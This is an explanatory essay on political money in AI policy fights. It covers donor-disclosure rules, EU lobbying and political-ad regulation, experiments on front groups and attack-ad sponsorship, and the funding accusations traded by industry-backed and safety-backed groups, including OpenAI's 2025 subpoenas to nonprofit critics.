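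This is almost the opposite of how the protection should work. The engineer could lose her job if she is named, and voters would learn almost nothing from her name, since $300 can't change what a committee does. They would learn a lot from the company's name, because the company stands to gain from the result and may have chosen the campaign's aims, and the campaign might collapse without it.

A company can also fear retaliation. If it funds a campaign against a president's AI policy, officials could take away its government contracts, which would be an abuse of power. Customers who stop paying for ChatGPT because they dislike OpenAI's politics, however, are exercising the same freedom as the company. Smaller groups are also at risk. OpenAI has used subpoenas to ask critical nonprofits about their funders, and donors might reasonably hesitate after hearing about that.

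Being publicly named as a donor takes far more courage for an employee than for a billionaire. Some people still think that even small donors should accept publicity, and their ideal is attractive. In a 2010 case about people who had signed a petition, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that having to stand up in public for political acts "fosters civic courage".

Under *Buckley*, a group can avoid disclosure if it shows a reasonable probability that its donors will face threats, harassment or reprisals. The Socialist Workers Party won such an exemption in Ohio in 1982 with evidence of threatening phone calls, hate mail and firings. A fair rule might combine this exemption with a much higher disclosure threshold, such as $10,000 or a tenth of a group's budget, whichever is lower. The threshold might never fall below about $1,000, to protect people who support very small groups. Such a rule would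 have kept the NAACP's members anonymous but identified the Garland Fund, its first large donor.

### The European Union's rules, and an example from Brussels

The EU already applies a version of this idea to lobbying. Its Transparency Register covers organizations that try to influence the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission. Registration is voluntary in name, but lobbyists must register to meet a commissioner or a senior official. Since 2021, groups that don't represent commercial interests have had to publish their budgets and name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the total. Under that rule, an American group like Public First Action would have to name any donor who gave more than a tenth of its budget. The register's main weakness is enforcement. An organization that gives false information can be removed and lose access to officials, but the register's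 staff can't fine it.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, goes further than American law. It covers paid messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections, so careful wording about candidates wouldn't exempt an ad. Each ad must carry a label naming its sponsor and direct people to a notice with details such as the amount spent. The notice must name whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, but it needn't list other donors.

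Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU because of the regulation, saying its rules were too broad or unworkable. Their withdrawal kept out some hidden sponsors, but it also deprived small charities of a cheap way to reach people. A rich trade association can manage without Facebook ads because it has lobbyists in Brussels.

In December 2023, the Commission also proposed rules on lobbying for governments outside the EU. Organizations paid to do this work would have to register, keep records and disclose what they received. Many civil society groups objected that the proposal resembled the "foreign agent" laws that some governments use to harass critics. It would have little effect on AI companies, since an American firm lobbying for itself isn't working for the American government.

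Much technology lobbying in Brussels goes through associations. CCIA Europe is an arm of an American trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Apple. In June 2025, it urged EU leaders to pause the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. That November, the Commission proposed delaying some of the law's strictest requirements. Dozens of European companies had also asked for a pause, so the proposal can't be attributed to CCIA Europe alone. The association was open about its sponsorship, and anyone could look up its members.

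It is harder to tell who funds associations that claim to speak for smaller firms. In 2022, three members of the European Parliament complained to the EU's transparency register that large technology companies had lobbied through groups that claimed to represent small businesses. The register's rule on large donors may not help much, because it applies to groups without commercial interests. An association of businesses can list Google as one of 40 members without saying whether Google pays 2% of its budget or most of it.

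## How people react when they learn who paid

The Supreme Court's case for disclosure depends on how people use the information. Experiments can measure how much people change their minds when they learn who sponsored a message, but judging whether the change is reasonable is harder because that also depends on whether the message was true.

### Front groups before and after exposure

*The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) followed 204 students at three midwestern universities for four weeks. It used three real organizations with reassuring names. The National Wetlands Coalition opposed limits on developing wetlands, Citizens for Better Medicare opposed federal control of drug prices, and Keep America Beautiful opposed regulation to reduce litter.

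All the students initially favored government action on the issue the researchers assigned them. In the second week, 116 read a general warning about front groups, while the other 88 read an unrelated editorial. In the third week, everyone read a press release from a front group. In the fourth, they read a news story that revealed the group's purpose and named a corporate sponsor (Exxon-Mobil, Merck or Pepsi-Cola).

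| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | At the start | After the press release | After the news story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action, all students | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Support among students without the warning | 5.51 | 5.13 | 5.27 |
| Support among students with the warning | 5.62 | 5.45 | 5.70 |
| Credibility of the front group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the corporate sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

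The press release lowered support for government action by about a quarter of a point and made the front group look better. The news story then brought the group's credibility well below its starting point and lowered the sponsor's by about half a point.

Pfau and colleagues conclude that exposure reversed the campaign's effect on opinion, but their average combines students who had read the warning with students who had not. Among those who had not, support fell by 0.38 points and recovered by 0.14, a little more than a third of the loss. With 88 students, that fraction is very uncertain. Still, most of the recovery came from students who had read the warning, and most people who see a real campaign get no such warning.

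In real life, many people who see a campaign never read the story exposing it. If only one in ten of the unwarned students had read the news story and the rest had kept their new opinions, the average loss of support would have been 0.37 points instead of 0.38. Exposure can therefore embarrass a sponsor but leave most of the campaign's effect on opinion in place.

The experiment doesn't show whether students disliked the sponsor or disliked being tricked, because the news story revealed both the sponsor and the deception. No students learned of the sponsor at the start, so their reactions can't be compared with reactions to open sponsorship. Every student also read a press release, so some of the changes over the four weeks may have had other causes. Pfau and colleagues add that students' political views are less stable than older people's, and that people outside an experiment pay less attention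 to such messages.

The evidence on warnings is mixed. In this experiment, the warning roughly halved the press release's effect on opinion, though it didn't make students think less of the front groups. *Building Resistance to Front Group Stealth*, a dissertation, reports that Robertson and colleagues did not find the same protection in 2010. Boman (2023) cites a 2013 study by Miller and colleagues in which warnings worked.

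A front group can also succeed by making people less sure of what they believe. In one experiment, people who used astroturf websites became more uncertain about the causes of global warming. That uncertainty may be enough for a sponsor that only wants to delay a law.

### Attack ads from groups nobody has heard of

Voters tend to punish a candidate who runs an attack ad, but they can't punish an unfamiliar group in the same way. *Attacks without Consequence?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2015) reports three experiments with negative ads that were identical except for the sponsor. It found that candidates can benefit when a party, or particularly an outside group, runs the ad for them.

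Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, showed people a fictional attack ad and varied who sponsored it and what people were told about its donors. The ad worked better when it came from an unknown group than when it came from a candidate, but about equally well once people knew who had funded the group. Ads from groups with small donors worked no better than ads from groups with large ones.

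How people get the information also matters. For *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky used a real ad by American Crossroads, a Republican super PAC, against Robin Carnahan, a Democratic Senate candidate in Missouri. Their 1,213 participants watched the ad, and some then received information about its funding. A plain list of the top five donors and their gifts made the ad less effective, but a news article naming the top donors had no apparent effect, according to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013). An article saying that the group kept its donors secret reduced the ad's effectiveness the most.

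The law professor Heather Gerken had proposed requiring groups with secret donors to admit it in their ads. *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea on 2,020 people recruited online. Participants watched an ad attacking a fictional state senator, Mike Erickson, that ended with one of several disclaimers. One said that an invented group, USA Forward, had paid for the ad and "does not disclose the identity of its donors". Another listed four donors who had given between $1.1 million and $3 million.

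The ad lowered Erickson's rating by more than a point on a five-point scale with every disclaimer, and the label about secret donors didn't weaken it. More people said they would vote for him after seeing the donor list than after seeing the label about secrecy, but the list's advantage over an ordinary disclaimer, or none, wasn't statistically significant. Nor was the difference between an ordinary disclaimer and none. Lesenyie reports a similar result, in most cases, from randomized experiments on disclaimers.

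The article about secrecy may have worked where the label failed because it presented secrecy as a problem and gave readers time to think about it. The label was a few words at the end of an ad, which viewers can easily miss.

Even information that viewers notice may not affect their votes. In an experiment with 390 Americans, people who saw only the finances of two candidates for governor avoided the one who depended on large donations or a single dominant donor. These effects disappeared among people who also saw the candidates' parties, ideologies and experience, though they still preferred candidates whose donors mostly lived in their own state. In-state money was also the only financial detail with a clear effect across four ballot measures, on subjects such as the minimum wage and marijuana.

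These results suggest that a voter who reads "Paid for by Think Big" will react about as if the ad had no sponsor. A list of Think Big's donors might make the ad less persuasive, but only if it included Leading the Future's own donors, such as Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans. In a general election, the candidate's party would probably matter more than who funded the ad. Funding may matter more in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party.

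### What congressional staff make of the groups they hear from

Legislators rely on their staff to tell them what constituents want. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed the most senior aides in House and Senate offices in August 2016. They asked each aide what share of people in their district or state supported each of five policies, then compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys.

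The aides' estimates of public support were often far off. Among them, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Aides whose bosses expected close elections were generally no more accurate than the others. Only 101 aides answered, 9.6% of those invited, and Democratic offices were somewhat overrepresented. But respondents otherwise resembled the full group in most of the ways the researchers could check.

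Aides who had more contact with business and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership groups made larger errors. The business and conservative groups may have misled them, or aides with mistaken ideas about the public may prefer to hear from those groups. Two experiments in the survey give some support to the first explanation. In one, aides were more likely to consider letters representative of their constituents if they came from businesses than if they came from ordinary constituents.

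The other was a list experiment, a method for asking about things people don't like to admit. Everyone sees a list of statements and reports only how many are true of them, but a random half get one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people for whom that statement is true. By this method, about 45% of aides had changed their opinion of a bill after a group gave their boss a campaign contribution. Because so few aides saw each list, the true share could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

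Viewers of attack ads discounted a message somewhat when they saw a list of its donors. But the congressional aides knew about the group's contributions, and the money seems to have helped its case with many of them. So a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic might do better with some congressional offices by writing under its own name than by setting up a coalition of parents.

Interviews with 18 of the aides help explain why paid campaigns are still worthwhile. Offices generally log every call, email and letter in a database, then count how many people want the legislator to vote for or against a bill. Those counts, which can include people a contractor recruited, often influence what staff recommend to the legislator. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that offices also ask stakeholders for their opinions.

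Politicians avoid some donors when the public can see the money. Shanor, McDonnell and Werner (2021) found in *Corporate Political Power* that companies with worse reputations shift from traceable political donations toward less traceable channels, such as lobbying. Companies that have become a political liability struggle to find politicians who will openly accept their support. But a candidate can refuse a company's check and still benefit from a super PAC's ads.

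### Whether voters distinguish between the two AI camps

No published experiment seems to have tested how people react to AI companies' political money, or whether they care which side it supports. The older experiments give some reason to doubt that voters would distinguish the two camps. USA Forward's donor list included "Ted Clayton" and "Telanova Technologies", invented names that gave viewers almost no clue to what the donors wanted, so any effect on viewers probably came from the size of the gifts. A list of Public First's donors would also show very large sums, and many voters may know as little about Anthropic's views on regulation as about Telanova's.

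Both networks also get much of their money from people who work for California companies. If voters elsewhere dislike out-of-state money, as the experiment with 390 people suggests, funding from Anthropic could hurt an ad in Texas as much as funding from Andreessen Horowitz.

The two members that resigned from OpenAI's child safety coalition were organizations, not voters, so their reaction is only suggestive. The principles they had endorsed had not changed. They may have objected to OpenAI itself or to not having been told about it. As with the students who read about Exxon-Mobil, it's hard to separate the two objections.

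A better test would show random groups of people the same ad about a chatbot bill, but tell each group that it was paid for by a different sponsor: OpenAI, Anthropic, a foundation, a teachers' union or an unnamed donor. Half of each group would see a version supporting the bill and half a version opposing it, because people may find a company more believable when it asks for rules that would cost it money. The researchers should also ask viewers whether the sponsor speaks for people like them, a question that seems to be missing from all the experiments described here.

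### Lost trust and lost representation

A fall in trust is weak evidence about whether a group can speak for the public unless the study also asks about that. The students who turned against Keep America Beautiful had learned that it was less independent than it looked, but they rated whether it seemed trustworthy or honest, not whether anyone had authorized it to speak or could hold it to account. A group can score well on such a scale because of its nice name, or badly even though thousands of members elect its leaders.

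A group's credibility can have little to do with how it represents its members. In the survey of congressional aides, 49% of those in Democratic offices said information from unions was very or extremely important to their advice, compared with 7% in Republican offices. Unions answer to their members in the same way whichever office they visit, so the gap probably reflects the parties' alliances more than any judgment about whom unions represent.

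A group funded by thousands of small gifts usually has a better claim to speak for many people than one with four rich donors. When Ridout and colleagues disclosed the donors, people became more skeptical, but they gave the small-donor group no advantage.

The evidence that disclosure also restores trust in politics as a whole is disputed. Shanor and colleagues cite evidence that traceable money strengthens people's belief that their views influence the political system. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure* argues that campaign finance laws have minimal effects on trust in government. The Roundtable is an association of philanthropic donors, so it has an interest in keeping donors' names private. Both claims could be true, because people can feel that their views count and still distrust the government.

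Disclosure can also make people too skeptical. The ad against Mike Erickson accused him of voting for a $100 million tax credit for companies that moved jobs overseas, and twice voting to raise his own pay. If he were a real senator, anyone could check those votes. A list of rich donors is a good reason to suspect the ad left out something in his favor, but it has no bearing on whether he cast the votes. A viewer who dismisses the accusation because of the list could be ignoring something true and important.

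General warnings carry a similar risk. The students who had read about front groups held on to their opinions better when they encountered one. But the warning, which came from a group the researchers had made up called "Citizens for Corporate Responsibility", might also have made them resist a good argument from an honest group. Pfau and colleagues didn't test this. If people learn to distrust every group with outside funding, honest groups that depend on grants will lose influence, while companies with their own lobbyists can still meet with policymakers.

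## What industry-backed and safety-backed groups accuse each other of

Industry-backed and safety-backed groups each try to discredit the other by pointing to its funders. Their accusations often mix claims that need different evidence. A filing or an announcement can prove that someone paid a group. Accusers usually infer from the payment that the funder controls what the group says, unless they have correspondence like the letters between the NAACP and the Garland Fund. It is harder still to prove that a group doesn't believe its own arguments or is secretly coordinating with others, and people who say so often have no evidence except the payment.

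### Few funders and many voices

The case against safety-backed groups starts with public facts about their funders. Coefficient Giving provides most of the money given by AI safety's largest funders, and the couple behind it invested early in Anthropic, as did Jaan Tallinn. A few wealthy donors pay for think tanks that propose rules, researchers who test AI models, fellows in government offices and some of the journalists who cover the subject. A senator who hears a warning from a think tank and then reads it in the news may think two independent sources agree, when the same donor paid for both.

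Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a "reinforcing system" in which alarming tests lead to subsidized news coverage, and the coverage leads to demands that give the testers more power. The article provides much stronger evidence of connections between groups than of control over them. It criticizes the chief executive of METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, for arguing for open borders, but those views have no bearing on whether METR's tests are accurate.

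The article's most detailed example is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he suggested ways for Facebook to limit Donald Trump's posts without banning him, such as delaying them or having experts review them. In 2023 he joined a committee advising OpenAI on ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in public participation. Ovadya did move from social media moderation to AI governance, but his move is poor evidence of a single coordinated safety movement, because OpenAI ran the grant program and OpenAI's president later became one of the largest donors to the opposing camp.

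Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* goes further, placing the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute in an infrastructure of "front groups, captive think tanks, and fiscal sponsors." According to a New York Post summary quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the total in the title combines $5.9 billion that donors had spent with $37.8 billion they had only pledged. Coefficient's past grants went to many causes, and AI received only about 40% of its giving even in 2025. The Future of Life Institute is hardly a front group, since the source of its fortune is public.

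Safety groups reply that their support is too broad for a few donors to have bought it. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue that united Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders. One foundation is unlikely to control all four, but the newspaper noted that these allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. Their agreement on a declaration is therefore weak evidence of how many people support the movement's other aims.

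More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter from Humans First, a campaign aimed at Trump's supporters, asking him to have the most powerful new models examined before release. Effective altruists helped start the campaign, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that this made some Trump allies wonder if it was "astroturf." The word would fit if the campaign hid that role from the people it recruited. If they knew, the campaign started the way most citizen groups do, with a patron's help.

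### Rules that might protect the leaders

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, which means getting the government to make rules that serve a company instead of the public. He also blamed the company for state laws that he said hurt startups. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California, according to Fortune (2025).

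Krishnan had a point about California. Most leading AI companies are based there, so its laws affect people in Ohio, who can't vote for its legislators. But "sneak" is the wrong word for SB 53, the AI transparency law he and Sacks had in mind, because an elected legislature debated it for months and the governor signed it publicly.

The usual argument that regulation hurts startups more than large companies is that it has fixed costs. Suppose a law costs every AI developer $2 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company with $20 million in revenue, but 0.004% for one with $50 billion. The larger company might welcome the law even if it had no safety benefits. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Dario Amodei pointed to the exemption for smaller developers in his reply to Sacks, and said startups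 were among Anthropic's most important customers.

A stronger version of the charge concerns the companies closest to Anthropic and inexpensive models. In the opinion piece *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Lowe Doescher (2026) argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Exempting startups doesn't answer this charge, because a rule could spare small companies and still restrict the inexpensive Chinese models that compete with Anthropic's. Another opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *Big AI subsidizes the Left* (2026), makes a similar complaint about both OpenAI and Anthropic, because their executives had warned Washington about those models.

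Whether a rule would protect Anthropic depends on the rule's details. If the government slowed every company's progress equally, the leader would keep its lead. If it capped how capable a model could be, the leader would reach the cap first and the others would catch up. Accusations of capture are therefore much more useful when critics specify the provision and who would gain from it.

Sacks's claim that Anthropic is insincere is harder to support. The company's gifts to Public First Action are documented, and so is Amodei's gift to a super PAC, which Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. But a company might make these gifts whether it feared AI or only wanted protection from competition. Some evidence suggests that the fear is real, or at least common in the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies,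 including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Few of the signers at rival companies would have wanted to help Anthropic beat their employers, though many may own shares that would gain from less competition.

Anthropic's motives would be easier to judge from its positions on rules where its interests conflict with its stated concerns. The charge of insincerity would be harder to believe if Anthropic supported a safety rule that hurt its business more than its competitors', or opposed a rule that would have shut competitors out without improving safety.

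### Patriotic names and a single federal law

Critics of the AI companies, in turn, accuse them and their investors of campaigning under names that hide who benefits. American Mission and Build American AI sound patriotic, and the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition sounds like a group of families. Their backers were investors, an OpenAI co-founder and OpenAI itself. The critics also say that a single federal policy sounds like regulation but could mean very little of it. If Congress canceled state AI laws and replaced them with only weak rules, the donors would have removed limits on their own businesses while claiming to want a national standard.

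The evidence of payment is strong here too, and OpenAI's child safety coalition is the clearest documented case of deception on either side. The groups' names are weaker evidence, because neither side's names identify its backers, whether Anthropic ("Public First" and "Jobs and Democracy") or Andreessen Horowitz ("American Mission").

Leading the Future says it is responding to a "vast force" that wants to slow AI down and create a "patchwork of regulation," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told the New York Post that a "huge ecosystem" was promoting "AI doomerism" without regard for the consequences. Leamer's criticism of rich donors would be more convincing if his group named its main donors. The patchwork argument is reasonable, though, because complying with many different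 state laws is expensive, especially for small companies.

There is also little reason to think the main donors are insincere. Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in 2023, two years before he first gave money to Leading the Future, arguing that technology, including AI, is the main source of human progress. He may be wrong, and he has a lot of money at stake, but he seems to believe what the group says.

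| Charge | Documented | Inferred | Only asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few rich people speak through many safety groups | Their grants, and their investments in Anthropic | They decide what the groups say | The groups don't believe their own warnings |
| Anthropic wants rules that protect it from competitors | Its political gifts and its support for SB 53 | The rules it supports would preserve its lead | Its fear of AI is a pretense |
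| AI companies and investors hide behind patriotic and family names | Leading the Future's donors, and OpenAI's funding of a child safety coalition | The donors choose each group's message | Their wish for a federal standard is a pretense |

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI tried to prove in court that a rival was behind some of its critics. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company and had led a $97.4 billion offer to buy it. In its counterclaims that April, OpenAI (2025) called the offer a "fake takeover bid" and asked the court to stop Musk's attacks.

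Musk told OpenAI's lawyers under oath that he had asked Mark Zuckerberg about helping to finance the bid, according to CTV News, though Zuckerberg didn't join. OpenAI then used subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to ask whether nonprofits that opposed its restructuring were working with Musk or Meta.

OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven groups, Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an article for The Verge. They were Encode, The Midas Project, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). OpenAI's lawyers also subpoenaed some of the groups' leaders personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

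The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who sides with Encode, reprinted all nine demands to that group in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. Five asked about ties to Musk, and some of those also asked about Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute. Another covered any attempt to buy OpenAI. The remaining three had no such limit:

- the name of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with amounts and dates
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure
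- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI

The last demand caused the most anger, because Encode was working to pass SB 53 when the subpoena arrived in August. A full answer would have shown OpenAI what Encode had said privately to legislators and former OpenAI employees about the bill. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case to intimidate its critics, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025).

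Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine part of a lawsuit. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funders, and that the other groups had campaigned against the same restructuring. He said lawyers usually ask for "all" documents and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only suggested how to fit the bill with other standards. Calvin pointed to the company's letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, which asked California to accept certain federal or international commitments in place of the state's own requirements. He argued that this could have exempted OpenAI from much of the law.

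Kwon's defense is stronger for Encode, which took part in the case, than for the other groups. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and has campaigned with several of the groups, said The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no brief in the case. He also said Encode's brief had included information about its funding.

Most of the groups that spoke publicly denied the suspected link to Musk and objected to OpenAI's wider demands. Encode said Musk didn't fund it and refused to turn over documents. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder and then its only employee, said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk. He also pointed out that the group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. He avoided handing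 over everything OpenAI had asked for, but insurers then refused to cover the group, at least one because of the dispute.

In August, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery." By the end of the month, a federal magistrate judge had blocked further requests about the bid and Meta's part in it, as Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. The ruling weakened one reason for questioning the nonprofits, but it doesn't seem to have settled what the nonprofits had to produce.

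OpenAI doesn't appear to have found any money from Musk or Meta behind the groups' campaigns. One of its clues was that CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The owners, an elderly couple, told The San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after the street. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million, but that was in 2015 and was widely reported at the time. Kwon said in October that the time for gathering evidence had ended with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. The groups had refused to answer many of them, so a hidden donor can't be ruled out, but OpenAI made the accusation with little evidence.

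OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary asked whether the groups' backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors." Some safety funders do hold stakes in Anthropic, including Tallinn, who helped found the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic had announced his investment publicly, so OpenAI didn't need a subpoena to learn about it. His stake is a real conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that Anthropic directed the institute's criticism of OpenAI.

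It is less clear whether OpenAI meant to frighten its critics. The breadth and timing of the demands are documented, and one could reasonably infer from them that it did. One could also infer that OpenAI's lawyers were aggressive by habit, as the reporter Timothy Lee suggested, though Kwon weakened that explanation by defending what they had done. Either way, small groups had to find lawyers, and others may have decided to criticize OpenAI less. OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great."

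A subpoena is also a poor substitute for a disclosure law, because it gives the donors' names to the company, not the public. OpenAI's lawyers demanded its critics' full donor lists, and five months later they set up the committee that recruited child safety groups without clearly telling them who was paying.

### The dispute after Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. His thread had 173 million views by September 25, and weeks of news coverage about the dangers of AI followed. Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk all endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced models. The three are bitter competitors, so Anthropic probably wasn't directing the others, but people who suspect that all large AI companies want protection could see their agreement as confirmation.

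Administration officials soon began to attack effective altruism. A Pentagon account called for "Americanism, not effective altruism," and Trump described fears of AI taking over the world as a hoax. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) notes that many effective altruists work at leading AI companies and that 70% of those in a 2024 survey leaned left. These facts help explain why the movement is a convenient target, but they aren't evidence about how dangerous AI is. The worry also extends far beyond the movement. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

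In a September 17 *Washington Examiner* investigation, Crozier says that allies of Anthropic back organizations that warn about AI, and the headline puts "independent" in quotation marks. Readers can check whether the payments were made, but the quotation marks also suggest that the funders control the organizations, which requires more evidence. "Allies" can also cover very different relationships. Anthropic's own gift to Public First Action is a much more direct link to the company than a grant from a foundation whose donors invested in Anthropic five years ago.

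Eight days later, Johnston accused the other side of the same thing. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), a Model Republic article, he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult," linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticizing METR. All nine became much more common right after Coxon resigned.

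Johnston concludes that much of the backlash came from overlapping accounts with ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and other political groups. He also found prolific critics with no known ties to the industry, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger. A few were on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismisses fears about AI as industry hype. He thinks the warnings help AI companies, whereas the White House thinks they threaten American AI. McQue's (2026) guide for NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, likewise describes a range of competing factions instead of two sides.

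The analysis is good evidence that people with an interest in avoiding regulation were among the loudest critics, but weak evidence of coordination. A resignation with 173 million views would lead many people to post in the same week without coordinating. Johnston also searched only for attacks on safety advocates, then checked who wrote them. If he had collected 10,000 posts praising Coxon, he would probably have found many by people paid through Coefficient's grants. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether the critics were unusually well connected.

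Other reporting gives more support to the idea of a deliberate campaign. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes an effort by Trump's allies to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism." Model Republic, in earlier work on paid links, found influencers who stood to earn money from posts calling Anthropic and OpenAI "woke." But nobody has shown that an AI company or investor ran the September backlash, or published evidence that a donor paid Coxon to resign.

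Johnston writes that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets." That is about right for their funding, since both camps depend on a few very rich backers.

### Who pays the investigators

Most of those who investigate the funding of AI advocacy have funders who favor one side of the dispute. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Johnston wrote the September analysis for Model Republic, which belongs to The Midas Project, a year after OpenAI subpoenaed him. The project's income of less than $75,000 predates Model Republic's work on influencers, so it is little evidence of who pays for that work now.

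The Foundation for Freedom Online was founded by Mike Benz, a State Department official in Trump's first term. It faults other groups for their donors, but its own donation link doesn't show who gives it money. The link leads to an account in the name of another organization, the Institute for Citizen-Focused Service, which seems to collect the donations. The billionaire Philip Anschutz has long owned the *Washington Examiner*, a conservative outlet that publishes both news about AI groups and opinion pieces attacking them.

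None of this makes their findings false. Readers can look up the posts Johnston cites, and the Foundation for Freedom Online links to Ovadya's proposals. Funding matters more for what an investigator leaves out. Model Republic has little reason to investigate its allies, and the Foundation has little reason to ask who funds the groups that attack METR.

The *Examiner* has also accused donors of shaping news coverage through the Tarbell Center, which pays journalists to work in other newsrooms. Cillian Crosson, who runs the center, replied that its fellows and the newsrooms have complete editorial autonomy. The payments are documented, but the claim that they influenced stories is an inference. The *Examiner*'s *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that NBC disclosed that Tarbell paid a fellow's salary and that the Future of Life Institute partly funded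 Tarbell.

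## When funding defeats a claim to represent people

Both AI camps often treat an opponent's funding as an answer to the opponent's argument. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein describes a similar case from Ghana in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014). In 2011, Oxfam and three Ghanaian groups published a report arguing that the country's health insurance scheme might cover as few as 18% of Ghanaians, while figures from the National Health Insurance Authority implied 62%. The agency accused Oxfam, which had helped to pay for the report, of trying to "tarnish a home grown African initiative." But Oxfam's money had no bearing on how many Ghanaians had insurance, and the agency's own estimate fell sharply after it later changed its way of counting.

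The argument that a group is wrong because it is paid also leads to contradictions. Suppose a group funded by Andreessen Horowitz says a law will drive startups out of California, and a group funded by Anthropic says it won't. If payment made a claim false, both claims would be false, but one of them must be true.

Who pays an expert matters when a legislator has to rely on the expert's word. Suppose she thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be safe or unsafe for children and can't test it herself. An independent expert would call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 30% of the time if it weren't. If he calls it safe, her estimate that it is safe should rise from 50% to 75%. The company's own expert would call it safe 98% of the time if it were safe and 60% of the time if it weren't, so his approval should raise her estimate only to 62%. But if the company's expert calls it unsafe,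 she should be 95% sure that it is, compared with 88% if the independent expert said so.

A group can be right about everything and still answer only to its donors, so a claim to represent people is different from a claim to be right. Political theorists disagree about how much it matters that a group answers only to its donors.

### Depending on the wrong people

The law professor Lawrence Lessig gives the best-known account of how dependence on funders can corrupt an institution without bribery. In *Institutional Corruptions* (2013), he imagines Lesterland, a country much like the United States, where about 145,000 people named Lester vote before everyone else. Only candidates who do very well with the Lesters can run in the general election, where all citizens vote. Candidates therefore learn to please the Lesters and avoid any issue that might threaten the Lesters' power.

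Lessig thinks large donors play the same part in American elections. The framers of the Constitution wanted a branch of Congress to be "dependent upon the People alone," but it now depends on funders too. He calls this "dependence corruption." It is a fault of the whole system, so even a legislator who behaves well is part of it.

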